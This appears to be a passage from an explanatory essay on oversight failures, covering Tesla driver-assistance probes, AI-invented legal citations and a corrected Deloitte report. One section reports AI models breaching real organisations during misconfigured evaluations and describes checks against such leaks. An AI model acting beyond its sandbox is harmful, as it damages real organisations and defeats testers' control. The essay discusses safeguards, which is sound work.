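NHTSA has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which also needs supervision. In March 2026, the agency moved an investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. One concern is again whether Tesla's systems warn drivers adequately.

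### Invented cases in court filings

In professional work, several people may handle a document before it takes effect, and each may assume that someone else has checked it. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury lawsuit against an airline in New York. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing that cited them without looking them up.

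The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He particularly objected that they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. The lawyer who had done the research said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. His only check had been to ask ChatGPT, which had made the error, whether one of the cases was real.

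The judge and the airline's lawyers caught the problem before it affected a ruling, but in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, the trial court issued an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order, as is common in some US courts, and the judge signed it. The wife pointed out the false cases on appeal. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500. The appeal judges suspected that generative AI had produced the citations but did not establish this.

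Several reviewers offer much less protection if each relies on the others. Suppose a lawyer, an opponent and a judge would each catch 80% of the invented cases they look up, and their misses are independent. If all three look up every citation, only 0.8% of invented cases get past them. If each looks up only one citation in five, each catches 16%, and 59% get past all three. The doctor's patients face the same risk if she counts on the pharmacist to catch wrong doses while the pharmacist assumes she has read the draft.

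### A corrected government report

Deloitte Australia made a similar mistake in a report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After the department published it in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist.

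In October 2025, the department published a corrected version that removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The new version also disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee and said it had resolved the matter with its client. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The recommendations may well have been sound, but readers could no longer use the references to judge them. The consultants and the department both had a chance to look up the references before publication. An outsider who knew the subject found the problem, as opposing parties did in the court cases.

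Academic peer review can fail in the same way. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Naito argues that reviewers can examine everything properly only while

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time that each needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. If the doctor has 200 drafts that each need 3 minutes and only 300 minutes to spare, she can properly check half of them. Her approval of the rest is a formality, even if she is conscientious.

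Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites supporting evidence from patent offices. When examiners had less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. The remedy depends on why the checks failed. Making one person responsible for looking up each reference would help if everyone had relied on others to do it, but would do little if that person had no time.

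### When an evaluation is not sealed off

AI agents can also cause harm when people wrongly assume that a limit is in place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The testers were relying on the evaluation setup to keep the consequences of the models' actions inside the test, but it did not do so.

A medical practice could make this kind of mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it tries out a new agent on what staff believe is a copy of the patient records, but the agent's account can also access the real ones. Any change the agent makes during the trial could then affect a patient. Before the trial, staff could use the agent's account to attempt a harmless change to a dummy entry in the real records, and start the trial only if the system blocks the change. They would need to repeat this test whenever the setup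 changed.

Someone watching only the agent's score could miss the problem, because an agent can complete its task well while acting in the wrong place. The practice would also need an alert for any access to the real records during a trial. This alert should have few false alarms, since no such access is legitimate.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports seldom include the number of uneventful uses, so they cannot show how risky a behaviour is. Suppose investigators find that drivers had repeatedly looked away before 90% of crashes under partial automation. If drivers also look away on 90% of uneventful trips, the finding is no evidence that doing so is dangerous. If they do it on only 30% of uneventful trips, the risk of a crash is 21 times higher on trips when they do:

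(0.9 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.7) = 21

There are good independent reasons to think that looking away is dangerous, but the crash reports alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

Even the number of incidents can be misleading, because a company that is better at detecting its crashes can look more dangerous. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB suggests that differences in the systems do not fully explain the gap. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an internet forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

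Counts of court cases, like the doctor's count of corrected drafts, include only errors that someone noticed. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about filings with AI-invented material had passed 500 entries by late 2025, but such a count can stay steady while the number of undetected errors grows.

Severe cases are also over-represented, because deaths and public embarrassments attract investigators. The NTSB did not examine trips on which a driver looked at the navigation screen for just as long and arrived safely, or on which an alert prevented a crash. Its report does cite a study of crash rates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems had no fewer crashes than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study is better evidence of these systems' average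 effect than any single investigation, although the cars dated from 2013 to 2019.

Blame may also fall on the last person in the chain. Naito uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. Newsday reported that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and courts fined the lawyers who had cited invented cases. They did have some control, since the driver chose to drink and speed, and the lawyers could have looked up the cases. But charging the driver and fining the lawyers did not change how BlueCruise measured attention or give a busy judge more time to read a draft order.

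Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the missed warning easier to see than it was at the time. When they watch the San Antonio recording, they focus on the stopped car in the middle lane because they know about the crash. To the driver, it was one dark shape during an ordinary trip, and the system had probably handled most of the traffic he had met before.
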